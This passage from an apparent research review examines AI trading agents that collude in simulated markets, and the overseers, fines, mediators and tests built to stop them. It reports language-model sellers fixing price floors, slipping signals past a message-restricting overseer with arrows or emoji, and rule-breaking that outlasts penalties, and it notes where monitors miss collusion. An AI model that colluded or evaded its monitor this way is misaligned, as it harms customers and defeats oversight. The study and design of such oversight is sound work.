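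Aldridge's theoretical follow-up in November lets trades move the price of a pool. It assumes that some agents always follow the last price movement, while others look for profit. With no outside price to trade against, the profit-seekers never gain by betting against the herd, but they can gain by trading just ahead of it, especially if many others do the same. In one simulation, 15% of the profit-seekers traded ahead of the herd at the start, and fewer than 1% still did by the end. When 40% did so at the start, the share rose to 98%. An instruction to make money was enough to produce this behaviour, which the pilot had needed a special bonus to imitate.

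The follow-up also suggests a test for monitors. Two markets can have the same volatility and trading volume even though herd-followers dominate one and traders who bet against the last price movement dominate the other. In an example where traders influence the price about as strongly as ordinary news does, price falls last an average of 6.3 periods in the first market and 1.2 in the second. A monitor can tell the markets apart by counting how often a rise follows a rise and a fall follows a fall. If the traders' influence is half as strong as that of the news, 108 periods are enough to keep the chance of error below 5%.

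Anyone could run this test on a public ledger. It would detect herding but would not show who owned the agents or whether they had agreed to trade together. The real prices from the pilot did not show a clear herding pattern over the full two years.

### Who else could carry the duty

If a pool has no operator, a legislator could place the duty on one of the businesses or groups that traders use to reach it, such as the website, the validators who add transactions to the ledger, the wallet provider or the stablecoin issuer.

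A website, or front end, is the easiest part of a crypto market for a regulator to find, but also the easiest for an AI agent to avoid. Its owner can hide a suspicious token or block an address. In 2021 Uniswap Labs, the company behind the best-known automated market maker, removed dozens of tokens from its website, but people could still trade them through the program. The extra effort may put off human traders, but an agent can send its orders directly to the program.

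Validators see transactions before they become final and can influence the order in which they are processed. But if one validator refuses to include a suspicious trade, another can include it a few seconds later. After the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, many Ethereum blocks left out transactions from the service, which obscures where crypto comes from, but other blocks included them. Almost all validators would have to cooperate to block a trade completely, which would give them a power over the market that its users had tried not to give anyone.

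Validators can also profit from the order of transactions. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno ran a validator and used it to take $25 million from trading bots in April 2023. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that a jury could not agree on a verdict in 2025 and that a judge acquitted the brothers of wire fraud and money laundering in November 2026. Whether or not this conduct is legal, putting people who can profit from reordering trades in charge of surveillance would repeat the conflict of interest that Nasdaq's dealers had.

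A wallet provider is a more promising monitor if it holds the keys that authorise an agent's payments. It can compare all its customers' trades, link accounts that share a login, and refuse a transaction before it reaches the ledger. Know-your-agent schemes, which tie an agent to a verified person or firm, would make those links more reliable.

But a wallet check can miss a scheme that looks harmless one transaction at a time. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a wallet's checks in a simulated market where they told language-model agents to play roles such as promoter and large investor. The wallet's software stopped only a small fraction of the requests it had classed as possible wash trades, and it did not control the agents' messages. Another AI reviewer with access to messages and other accounts might do better. A determined manipulator could still avoid that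 reviewer by letting the agent keep its own keys, which requires no wallet provider.

Stablecoin issuers are harder to avoid, because many traders want to end up with something worth a dollar. An issuer can freeze its tokens at an address without knowing who owns the address. In 2022, Circle froze USDC, the stablecoin it issues, at addresses linked to Tornado Cash. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Issuers are therefore useful for enforcing others' decisions.

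Stablecoin issuers are less suitable for deciding what counts as manipulation. An issuer can follow its own tokens on the ledger, but it has no special access to the agents' instructions or messages. A manipulator can also swap stablecoins for another asset before anyone reacts. Freezing the pool would stop the trading more reliably, but would also lock up the money of everyone who had supplied stablecoins to it.

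## Learning traders in a simulated market with a market maker

The learning agents in the crypto pilot each traded alone on past prices, so they had no rivals to react to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put several learning programs into one simulated market and let their orders move the price. Each program was built only to maximise its own profits, and the programs could not communicate. They still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, and earned more as a result.

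### The market

In each period of the simulation, four kinds of participant trade a new asset that expires when the period ends, much like an option on its last day.

- Informed speculators, such as hedge funds, know exactly what the asset will be worth. The learning programs play this role, and the main experiments have two of them.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash.
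- Long-term investors ignore the news. They buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above.
- A market maker receives the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, sets one price for everybody and takes whatever is left over. It tries to avoid both a large inventory and a price far from the true value.

Suppose the asset is usually worth $10 but will be worth $16 today, and every 100 units of net buying raise the price by $1. Ignoring noise, two speculators who know the asset will be worth $16 get these results.

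| | A's order | B's order | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 200 | 200 | $14.00 | $400 | $400 |
| Both act as a cartel | 150 | 150 | $13.00 | $450 | $450 |
| A breaks ranks | 225 | 150 | $13.75 | $506 | $338 |

If B orders 200 units, A cannot do better than to order 200 as well, which makes $400 the competitive benchmark. Both earn more if they both order less, but each then has an incentive to order more.

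Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how much of the gap between competition and a perfect cartel the speculators close:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If each speculator in the example earned $437.50, the index would be 37.50 ÷ 50 = 0.75. The average index was roughly the same in the experiment with little noise, where profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The index can be this high when profits rise so little because even a perfect cartel of two has little to gain in this kind of market. In the example, it would raise profits by an eighth.

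### How the programs learn

The speculators use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the value of every possible order in every situation, counting both immediate and later profits. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 price levels, 10 asset values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries.

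After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, set at 0.01, and ρ is the value of a dollar next period compared with a dollar now, set at 0.95. Suppose a program values an order of 150 units at $8,900. It places the order, earns $450, and arrives in a situation where its highest estimate for any order is $9,000. The new estimate for the 150-unit order is 0.99 × 8,900 + 0.01 × (450 + 0.95 × 9,000), or $8,901.

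One trade changes the estimate by a dollar, so learning is slow. At first the programs mostly choose orders at random. The chance of a random choice then falls towards zero, and they increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued each run until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

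### Collusion through punishment

When there is little noise, the last price is a good guide to how aggressively the speculators traded. In the example, where the asset is worth $16, a price of $13 rather than $14 means that they held back. The programs learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large orders after a strong one, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. A speculator who trades aggressively while the other holds back makes extra money once, then earns less than usual in the next period because both trade aggressively.

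The programs have no concept of a rival or of punishment. Dou and colleagues explain the pattern through the way the estimates develop.

1. While both programs choose at random, large orders earn the most, so their estimates rise.
2. As random choices become rare, both programs place large orders. These now earn much less because both programs are pushing up the price, and the estimates fall.
3. Occasional experiments show that small orders do better after a moderate price move. They also keep the next price moderate, so the same situation returns and the estimates for small orders rise further.
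4. After a strong price move, large orders still have the highest estimates, so both programs go back to them for a while.

Three tests support this account. In one, the researchers forced a trained program to order more for one period. It gained and its rival lost, and in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Another test added an unexpected noise order. The programs did not react when the noise order was 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, but at 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% they switched to aggressive trading, about equally strongly at each size. The programs therefore "punish" a large random order as readily as a rival's. The most convincing test removed the last price from the information the programs could use, and the collusion index fell to zero.

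### Collusion through biased learning

Heavy noise hides the rival's behaviour, so price triggers no longer work. The programs still earned more than competitors would, because they learned badly.

Larger orders lead to more extreme results. Suppose noise traders in the earlier example buy 1,000 units and push up the price by another $10. Each speculator loses $1,600 if both compete, but $1,050 if both place the smaller, cartel-sized orders. If the noise traders sell 1,000 units instead, each speculator makes $2,400 by competing and $1,950 with cartel-sized orders.

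After bad luck with a large order, a program lowers its estimate of the order's profit and avoids that order, so it seldom discovers that the estimate is too low. After good luck, it keeps placing the order, and ordinary results gradually bring the estimate back down. Estimates that are too low therefore last longer than those that are too high, and this affects large orders most. Dou and colleagues call this "over-pruning", since the program discards aggressive strategies it should have kept. They nickname the result "artificial stupidity" and collusion that uses price triggers "artificial intelligence".

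When the researchers forced one program to order more in this market, it again gained at its rival's expense. The rival did not react, but the program still returned to its smaller order, so it had been passing up profits it could have taken without punishment.

The index is highest when noise is very low or very high. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, says the programs did not collude in the middle range, but the original study describes profits as above the competitive level throughout the range, though lowest in the middle. Biased learning also dominated at every noise level when the long-term investors had little influence, because the market maker concentrated on working out the asset's true value and speculators had to trade more cautiously to avoid revealing what they knew.

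Calling all of this collusion is contentious. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results: the traders earn more than they would under competition, and any of them could gain in the short term at the others' expense by deviating. This definition suits an economist measuring harm, but Brown's objection has some merit, especially for biased learning, where two programs that make the same mistake are not obviously doing anything a court could forbid.

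The difference also matters for remedies. A regulator that limits a program's memory might prevent price triggers, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could worsen the bias against aggressive orders, the other cause of high profits.

### Who pays for the profits

Dou and colleagues report average profits and losses per period in the model's own units. The market maker roughly broke even each time.

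| Noise | Each speculator | Long-term investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +54 | −108 | About 0 |
| High | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Extreme | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Most of these losses would occur without collusion, because the speculators know the asset's value and the others do not. If profits in the low-noise market were 10% above the competitive level, two competing speculators would have earned about 49 each, and collusion would account for roughly 10 of the long-term investors' loss of 108.

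Collusion also makes prices less reliable for other users of the market. In the example, the cartel price of $13 is $3 below the asset's true value, while the competitive price is $2 below. Dou and colleagues measure how well prices reflect information by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of random orders. Cutting the speculators' orders from 200 to 150 units reduces this measure by 44%. Liquidity, measured here by how little a random order disturbs the market maker's inventory, also falls as collusion increases. These effects appear whether the programs collude through punishment or through biased learning.

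Simulations with two to nine speculators showed less collusion when there were more of them. With low noise, the collusion index fell once there were at least four. Making the programs put less weight on future profits also reduced collusion sustained by the threat of punishment, but it had little effect on collusion from biased learning, which does not depend on that threat.

### Pushing a price past its value

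The programs in the collusion study react to the present situation and learn what tends to follow it. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second study by the same three researchers, in which the programs have a planning module. The module helps them anticipate how a trade now will change the situations they trade in later, so they can learn a strategy that loses money at first but makes money later.

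The market also includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs bet against prices that look wrong, but their means are too limited to correct the price fully. When good news arrives, the speculators buy together and push the price above the asset's new value. The feedback investors follow, and the speculators sell to them until the price returns to that value. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

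Suppose good news raises a share's value from $10 to $12. The speculators buy 100 shares at an average of $11.50 while the price is rising, and later sell them to feedback investors at an average of $13.50, making $200. The feedback investors lose $150 because they paid $13.50 for shares worth $12. The other $50 comes from the people who sold to the speculators at $11.50.

Coordinating this scheme is harder than simply holding back. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others, which could end the scheme early. If a speculator spoils the plan before a large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. According to Dou, the programs overcame both obstacles by learning "compounded" price-trigger rules, again without communicating. They settled on this destabilising behaviour when feedback trading was strong.

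The basic idea predates AI. Aldridge cites work by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showing that rational speculators may amplify the trades of trend-followers. The new finding is that several programs can learn to amplify those trades together. Goldstein finds this more worrying than the collusion result because it makes prices more volatile as well as less informative.

The scheme is hard for a monitor to spot because the speculators need not place fake bids or trade with themselves. Each agent's record would show it buying on good news and later taking a profit, as many honest traders do. The suspicious part is that several agents bought at prices above the asset's value and then sold to trend-followers at about the same time.

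### From the simulation to a real exchange

Goldstein argues that experiments on AI traders carry over to real markets unusually well. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a market, but algorithms "do not know the difference." Researchers can also cheaply repeat the experiments thousands of times. Market data are less useful for now because they do not show which traders use which algorithms.

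That argument is incomplete because a Q-learning program, though unaffected by being watched, may still behave differently in a real market than in the simulation. There, every asset's true value comes from the same distribution, both speculators know that value exactly, and no new speculator can enter when profits are high. Free entry does not always prevent collusion, though, since Nasdaq dealers' custom of avoiding odd-eighth quotes lasted for decades despite it.

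The length of training is a stronger objection. If one period lasted a second, 20 million periods would take more than three years of US stock-market trading, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train trading programs in simulated markets before using them with real money. That solves the problem of speed, but the programs in the experiments learned against each other, whereas rival firms would normally train theirs separately. For the learned behavior to carry over, a program would have to meet rivals in the real market that behaved much like those in its training.

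It is uncertain whether traders that learn in different ways would still collude. Dou and colleagues gave the speculators different learning rates and report that their results hold across a broad range of settings, but all the speculators were still Q-learners. In a pricing experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a seller run by a language model tried to hold its price steady, but its Q-learning rival kept changing its own price. The language model then cut its price from 1.59 to 1.51, and the pair never settled on high prices. Diversity among agents could therefore be a safeguard, but a weak one if most firms bought the same model, since *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that such agents may also share their errors.

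Q-learning is old and simple, but better programs would not necessarily compete harder. When Dou and colleagues gave the speculators a longer memory or more data about past orders, collusion through price triggers became stronger. Better programs seem more likely to undermine collusion that comes from biased learning, because a firm whose program detected the missed profits could take them. But the researchers regard the bias as a general feature of reinforcement learning that persists in sophisticated systems.

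The experiments make a good case that learning traders can collude without agreement or communication, but they are much weaker evidence of how common such collusion would be. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech from May 2024, Hall attributed the risks to possible future trading agents, "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today". Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has already approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, though this does not show that any such program has colluded.

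### What the market maker could notice

The simulated market maker keeps the last 10,000 periods of asset values, prices, long-term investors' orders, and the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders. It uses this data to estimate how the long-term investors respond to prices and what a given amount of buying implies about the asset's value. But it does not see who sent each order, and it has no estimate of how a competitive speculator would trade. If the speculators all cut back, the market maker adjusts its estimates and treats the smaller orders as normal.

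It could learn more from the same record by averaging many periods in which the asset was worth $16. In the earlier example, this would cancel out the noise and show that the speculators bought 300 units in total, rather than the 400 they would have bought under competition. But a single informed speculator would also buy 300, so the market maker would have to know how many speculators there were before it could suspect collusion.

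When there is little noise, it could also check whether unusually strong price moves are often followed by a short burst of aggressive trading. This would be a useful screen for price triggers, but it would find nothing in a market with biased learning, where the programs do not react to one another.

The market maker also has little reason to look for collusion. In the model, it incurs a small penalty for inaccurate prices but gets no reward for protecting investors, and it breaks even while others bear the losses. A real market maker might care more if bad prices drove customers away, but the speculators would be customers too. Dou and colleagues' results held when the market maker also used Q-learning, so making it more adaptable was not enough to restore competition.

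An exchange that could link orders to accounts would at least know that two firms had each bought 150 units. To show that 200 was the competitive amount, it would also need to know what each firm believed the asset was worth. PJM's monitor can estimate a power plant's costs from the price of fuel, but a hedge fund's forecast is private. The fund has the forecast and the program, and can test how the program responds when a rival trades more aggressively, but it also keeps the profits if the program has learned to collude.

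## Language-model agents that trade and talk: what overseers changed

The Q-learning traders responded only to rewards, so nobody could have told them to stop colluding. Traders built on language models can follow written instructions, but they can also write to one another. Since 2025, researchers have put such traders in simulated markets and added overseers, which could be another AI agent, a set of enforced rules, or a neutral party that completes trades. Enforced rules generally worked better than a written ban. But one overseer lost nearly all its influence over prices once the sellers' own boss demanded high margins.

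### Five sellers, an overseer and a demanding boss

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market in which language models acted as five buyers and five sellers. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every seller could post an asking price for one lot and every buyer could post a bid. The market then matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. If a buyer bid $94 and a seller asked $92, they traded at the midpoint, $93. The agents could see the posted prices and recent trades, and they kept notes from one round to the next. They were told to make as much profit as possible for their company.

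In the standard version, all the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers. The researchers then changed one or two conditions at a time.

- No messages: sellers could see one another's prices but could not write to each other.
- Overseer: an AI agent read the sellers' messages each round and scored them for collusion from 1 to 4. The sellers knew about it, and their instructions said that colluding would cost them their trading licence. After a score of 4, no seller could send more than five characters at a time for the rest of the session.
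- Pressure: a message from the chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of the agent's sales and would "decommission" it if margins were poor.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

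The overseer lowered the average price by about $4, but it made almost no difference when the boss applied pressure. Another AI model scored how far the sellers' private reasoning showed an intention to coordinate. As with prices, the scores were higher when sellers could send messages and lower with the overseer. Under pressure, they were very high from the start. The effect of messages on prices is less certain, because the ranges of plausible averages with and without messages overlap.

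The overseer brought prices down to roughly the level charged by sellers who could not write to each other at all. Much of its effect may have come from restricting sellers' messages, and little from their fear of losing a licence. Some sellers still signalled despite the restriction, using a downward arrow, an emoji or the word "wait", and five characters are enough to write a price such as 96.50.

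The boss's message was about the price of each sale, not total profit, and the sellers followed it. At $96.26, a seller makes about $16 per lot, so a total profit of $378 implies that the five sellers sold roughly 23 of a possible 150 lots. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that sellers under pressure might hold out for high prices even without coordinating. At least one did coordinate, urging the others to stay above $96.57. Either way, the high prices came from an instruction inside the firm, and the overseer read only the messages between sellers. A deployer could have found that instruction immediately, but here the deployer had written it.

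Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price. This is partly a convention, because with five buyers and five sellers each trading one lot, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than whether a price is above $90.

The choice of model also mattered somewhat. In a separate comparison, prices averaged $91.44 when all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 with a mix of the two. The Claude sellers were more willing to lower their prices to make a sale. The ranges for these averages overlap too, however.

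### Price floors in an optional chat

A less formal experiment tested more models. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on simulated auctions with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents submitted prices without seeing one another's current offers, and they had an optional chat channel. Their instructions did not mention coordination.

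All 13 models used the channel to fix prices in at least some games. In one, a seller running on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed that the three sellers ask 65, 66 and 67, which it said would guarantee three high-priced trades. Other sellers agreed to take turns winning. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored the illegality of each agent's conduct out of 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, and Grok 3 Beta did so in 19%.

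These percentages deserve little weight. The judge, o3, was also one of the models being tested, and the post does not compare prices with those in a market without chat. The instructions may also have encouraged bad conduct, since they described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system. Some of the supposed collusion was a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price. In one case, a seller running on Claude Opus 4 asked 40 and had the buyer bid 64, so that they traded at 52. Such an agreement undermines a sealed auction but would be an ordinary sale in a peer-to-peer market.

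The post is reasonable evidence that models from 2025 would propose a price floor unprompted. It doesn't show whether they would have obeyed an explicit ban.

### A ban compared with enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a ban in a market where two firms each produced two goods. Every round, each firm's language model decided how much of each good to make. The more the firms made in total, the lower the price. The models could not send messages, but they could see each other's past output and collude by dividing the market, each leaving one good to the other.

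Suppose the price of each good is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms make. Firm 1 can make good A for $40 and good B for $50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs.

| | Each firm's output of its cheaper good | Each firm's output of the other good | Price of each good | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 47 | 27 | $63 | $1,444 |
| Firms divide the market | 60 | 0 | $70 | $1,800 |

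Firms with different costs specialise somewhat even when they compete, so the researchers measured how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive level. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The complete division in the example would count as severe.

The study tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings, with 90 runs under each of three regimes. In the first, the firms tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned that someone might be monitoring them, but firms that disobeyed faced no penalty. The third regime replaced the ban with published rules and automatic penalties.

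1. Before trading starts, the system issues a fixed rulebook. It lists the statuses a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended), what moves a firm between them, and the penalty at each stage.
2. A detection program, the "Oracle", checks the public record of output for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at once, output staying unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a good, and a firm concentrating on one good. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
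3. When the record crosses a threshold, the Oracle opens a case. A second program, the "Controller", can apply only the penalty that the rulebook allows for the firm's current status.
4. A firm first gets a warning. Fines then rise from 35% to 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Persistent coordination can lead to a temporary suspension.
5. The Controller records each action in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. Both firms receive a notice of their own status, their rival's status and how to recover.
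6. Two rounds of better conduct earn a credit, which a firm can use to reduce its fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions also expire.

The penalties should deter collusion if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 per round. If the system penalises it half the time, the penalty must be at least $711 to cancel that gain. A 35% fine takes only $630 of the $1,800 profit, so it is too small by itself. A 75% fine takes $1,350, which is enough.

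| | Left alone | Told not to collude | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The ban had little effect overall. With it, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Enforced rules lowered the grade in all six pairings.

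Reading the rules was not enough to make the firms comply. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms only 12 times and blocked another 244 requests for suspension because the coordination had not lasted long enough.

Fines may not explain all of the improvement. The notices also advised firms to diversify across goods, which would improve their grade. The researchers did not test notices without fines, so firms might have responded partly to the repeated, specific advice.

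The grades also leave out prices. If each firm in the example made 30 units of each good, total output of each good would still be 60 and the price would still be $70. Each firm would earn $1,500, more than under competition, but the run would receive a grade of 0 because neither firm specialised. The Oracle's check for unusually similar output might catch this, but the headline results would not show it. Total profits did fall, from about $79,800 when the firms were left alone to $66,800 under enforced rules, but part of that drop came from the fines.

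### When instructions work

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions to language-model pricing agents substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used two of their prompts with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in a two-seller market over 300 rounds.

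Garra's collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price a monopolist would charge. It averaged 0.57 when the prompt included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". With the other prompt, which included a reminder that a lower price than a competitor's usually brings more sales, the index averaged −0.17, slightly below the competitive level, without any regulator.

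Garra then tried three remedies on the agents with the first prompt.

| Remedy | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
| A penalty for overcharging | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 |

The penalty grew as a seller kept its price too high:

profit after penalty = profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

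If a seller earned $30, had an accumulated overcharge of $20 and faced a 10% chance of detection, it would see a profit of $28. Garra never told the agents about the penalty, so they could respond only to lower profits. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty took less than 5% of their profit on average, and their prices were about 2% above the competitive level.

The third seller had the largest effect, but its arrival would have put pressure on prices even without collusion. Each version had only seven runs. Garra also knew the exact competitive price, because the experiment used a known formula for demand. A regulator would have to estimate that price, and an estimate that was too low would penalise honest sellers.

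*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports a pricing experiment in which GPT-5 Mini did respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, although it had colluded more after the ban in the two-good market. Whether the same model follows a ban can apparently vary by market.

Overseeing individual decisions has similarly unpredictable effects. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three overseers: one that only logged pricing decisions, one that could ask an agent to revise its price once, and one that could veto the price. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while a request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under all three overseers.

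A ban takes almost no effort to add, so a deployer might as well include one, but it protects customers only weakly. A firm that gains from high prices has little reason to find the wording that prevents them, and outsiders normally cannot read the instructions it gives its agents.

### Penalties that come too late

The penalty in Garra's experiment applied from the start. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what happens when penalties arrive after agents have learned to break a rule together. Two agents checking computer code had to reject each other's work unless they received a complete record of it, but the record was always too long to send. They usually earned 10 points for accepting good work, so they learned to accept it without the record.

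After each pair had done this twice, Cahyono introduced a 10-point penalty for every such acceptance. In some runs the agents saw only a lower reward, while in others they also received an audit message naming the violation. The table shows how often both agents in a pair continued to break the rule.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty only | Penalty and audit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
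| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The penalty alone had no statistically significant effect. But it was fairly small, since it only cancelled the usual reward for accepting good work, and the agents had just four more rounds to react, while Garra's sellers had hundreds. The experiment suggests that an overseer should tell an agent what it did wrong, although this made only a modest difference for two of the three models.

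Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every case. Replacing only one agent was less effective. The newcomer followed the rule at first, but the remaining agent often kept breaking it, and if the rewards continued, many pairs soon went back to breaking it together. These agents were waiving an impossible rule, not fixing prices, so traders might behave differently. But the result points to deployers' power to erase what an agent has learned, which venues usually lack even though they can exclude or fine the agent.

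### A mediator that traders vote for

The overseers described so far tried to stop traders from colluding. When agents trade directly, one side may also cheat the other by taking the goods and delivering nothing in return. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested several ways to prevent this in a market without money.

Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each could make one good and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it received of a good it needed. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each good it needed therefore had a net gain of 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 points. If one of its partners took a unit and gave nothing in return, the net gain fell to 1 point.

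The most successful arrangement was a neutral mediator, a program that could complete trades for the agents.

1. At the start, agents propose rules for the mediator and vote on them.
2. For each trade, both sides decide separately whether to hand it over. The service is free.
3. If both do, the mediator applies the rule they voted for, such as exchanging the goods on the agreed terms. Neither side can cheat.
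4. If only one does, a second rule applies, such as cancelling the trade.
5. If neither does, they trade directly and either could cheat.

Ng and Shen gradually added programmed cheats, which made up 16 of the 34 agents by the end. They then compared the average total earnings of the honest agents.

| Arrangement | Points per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Voted mediator | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop partners and seek new ones | 1,352 |
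| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Ng and Shen's system of fines, adapted from one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, did only slightly better than communication alone. Complaints and private punishment did worse. Agents had to give up some of their own points to use either, so they rarely complained and left it to others to punish cheats. Each arrangement was run only once, so the small differences could be due to chance, but the mediator's lead is fairly large.

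Agents handed 57.8% of their trades to the mediator, and none of the rest ended in cheating either. Ng and Shen think the option of using the mediator deterred cheating even in trades that didn't use it. That is possible, but the agents also remembered who had cheated them and could refuse to deal with those partners. Without a comparable figure for the market that had no mediator, it is hard to tell how many broken deals the mediator prevented.

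Agents lost 6 points for breaching a contract, twice the value of a unit, yet they broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. The mediator made cheating impossible, which worked better than punishing it. Contracts also discouraged trade, and agents made 2,717 trades under them, compared with 8,330 under the mediator. The mediated market survived attacks by more deceptive agents, although honest agents earned less.

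A mediator of this kind would be useful in a peer-to-peer market, where no venue guarantees delivery. But it does nothing about collusion. If every seller of folding bikes had agreed to ask at least $65, the mediator would still complete each sale at $65.

### What each overseer could see and do

| Overseer | What it saw | What it could do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI overseer in Agrawal and colleagues' metals market | Messages between sellers | Restrict messages | High prices without messages, and orders from a boss |
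| Oracle and Controller of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Every firm's output and market share | Warn, fine and suspend | Collusion that stays below its thresholds |
| Garra's penalty | All prices and the true competitive price | Reduce profits | Overcharging, if its competitive price were too high |
| Ng and Shen's mediator | Trades that agents handed to it | Complete or cancel a trade | Price-fixing, and trades made without it |

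An overseer that reads messages can find an agreement, but it would have found nothing in the two-good market, where the firms divided the goods without writing to each other. Monitoring output or prices can catch that kind of collusion. Like PJM's cap on power plants' offers, it also doesn't require proof of intent. But it depends on a good competitive benchmark, which the researchers had because they designed the markets.

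Most of these markets were also very small. In the pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient sellers kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Overseers tested on two firms may therefore have faced a harder problem than they would in a crowded market. But 30 rounds give sellers little time to learn how to avoid an overseer, and a real agent might trade for months. Many of the models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer models in Cahyono's experiment differed so much from one another that current traders may not respond in the same way.

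The researchers also gave their overseers advantages that few real monitors have. The overseers earned nothing from trading, had no customers to lose and did not have to pay for their own work. The NASD's dealer-filled committees lacked that independence. The overseers in the experiments also knew exactly which agent was which, and the agents could not leave. A firm in the two-good market that lost all its profit to fines had nowhere else to sell, whereas an agent in a peer-to-peer crypto market could open a new account with a clean record.

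## Testing agents for collusion: reasoning, prices and probes

Researchers gave the overseers in these experiments the evidence they needed, such as every message between sellers or the true competitive price. A monitor of a real market has to find its own evidence, which is spread across different organisations.

| Test | Records needed | Who normally has them |
|---|---|---|
| Read an agent's written reasoning | Reasoning logs | The deployer, and sometimes the model developer |
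| Screen the market's prices | Every seller's prices, with information on costs and demand | A venue, or anyone if the trades are on a public ledger |
| Audit one seller's prices | That seller's prices, sales and costs | The deployer |
| Force a price cut and see how rivals respond | Working copies of the agents and their market | The deployers, with the developer's help |
| Review a sequence of trades and messages | Several agents' messages, orders and balances | A venue with its own chat channel, or else several separate firms |

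### Reading an agent's reasoning

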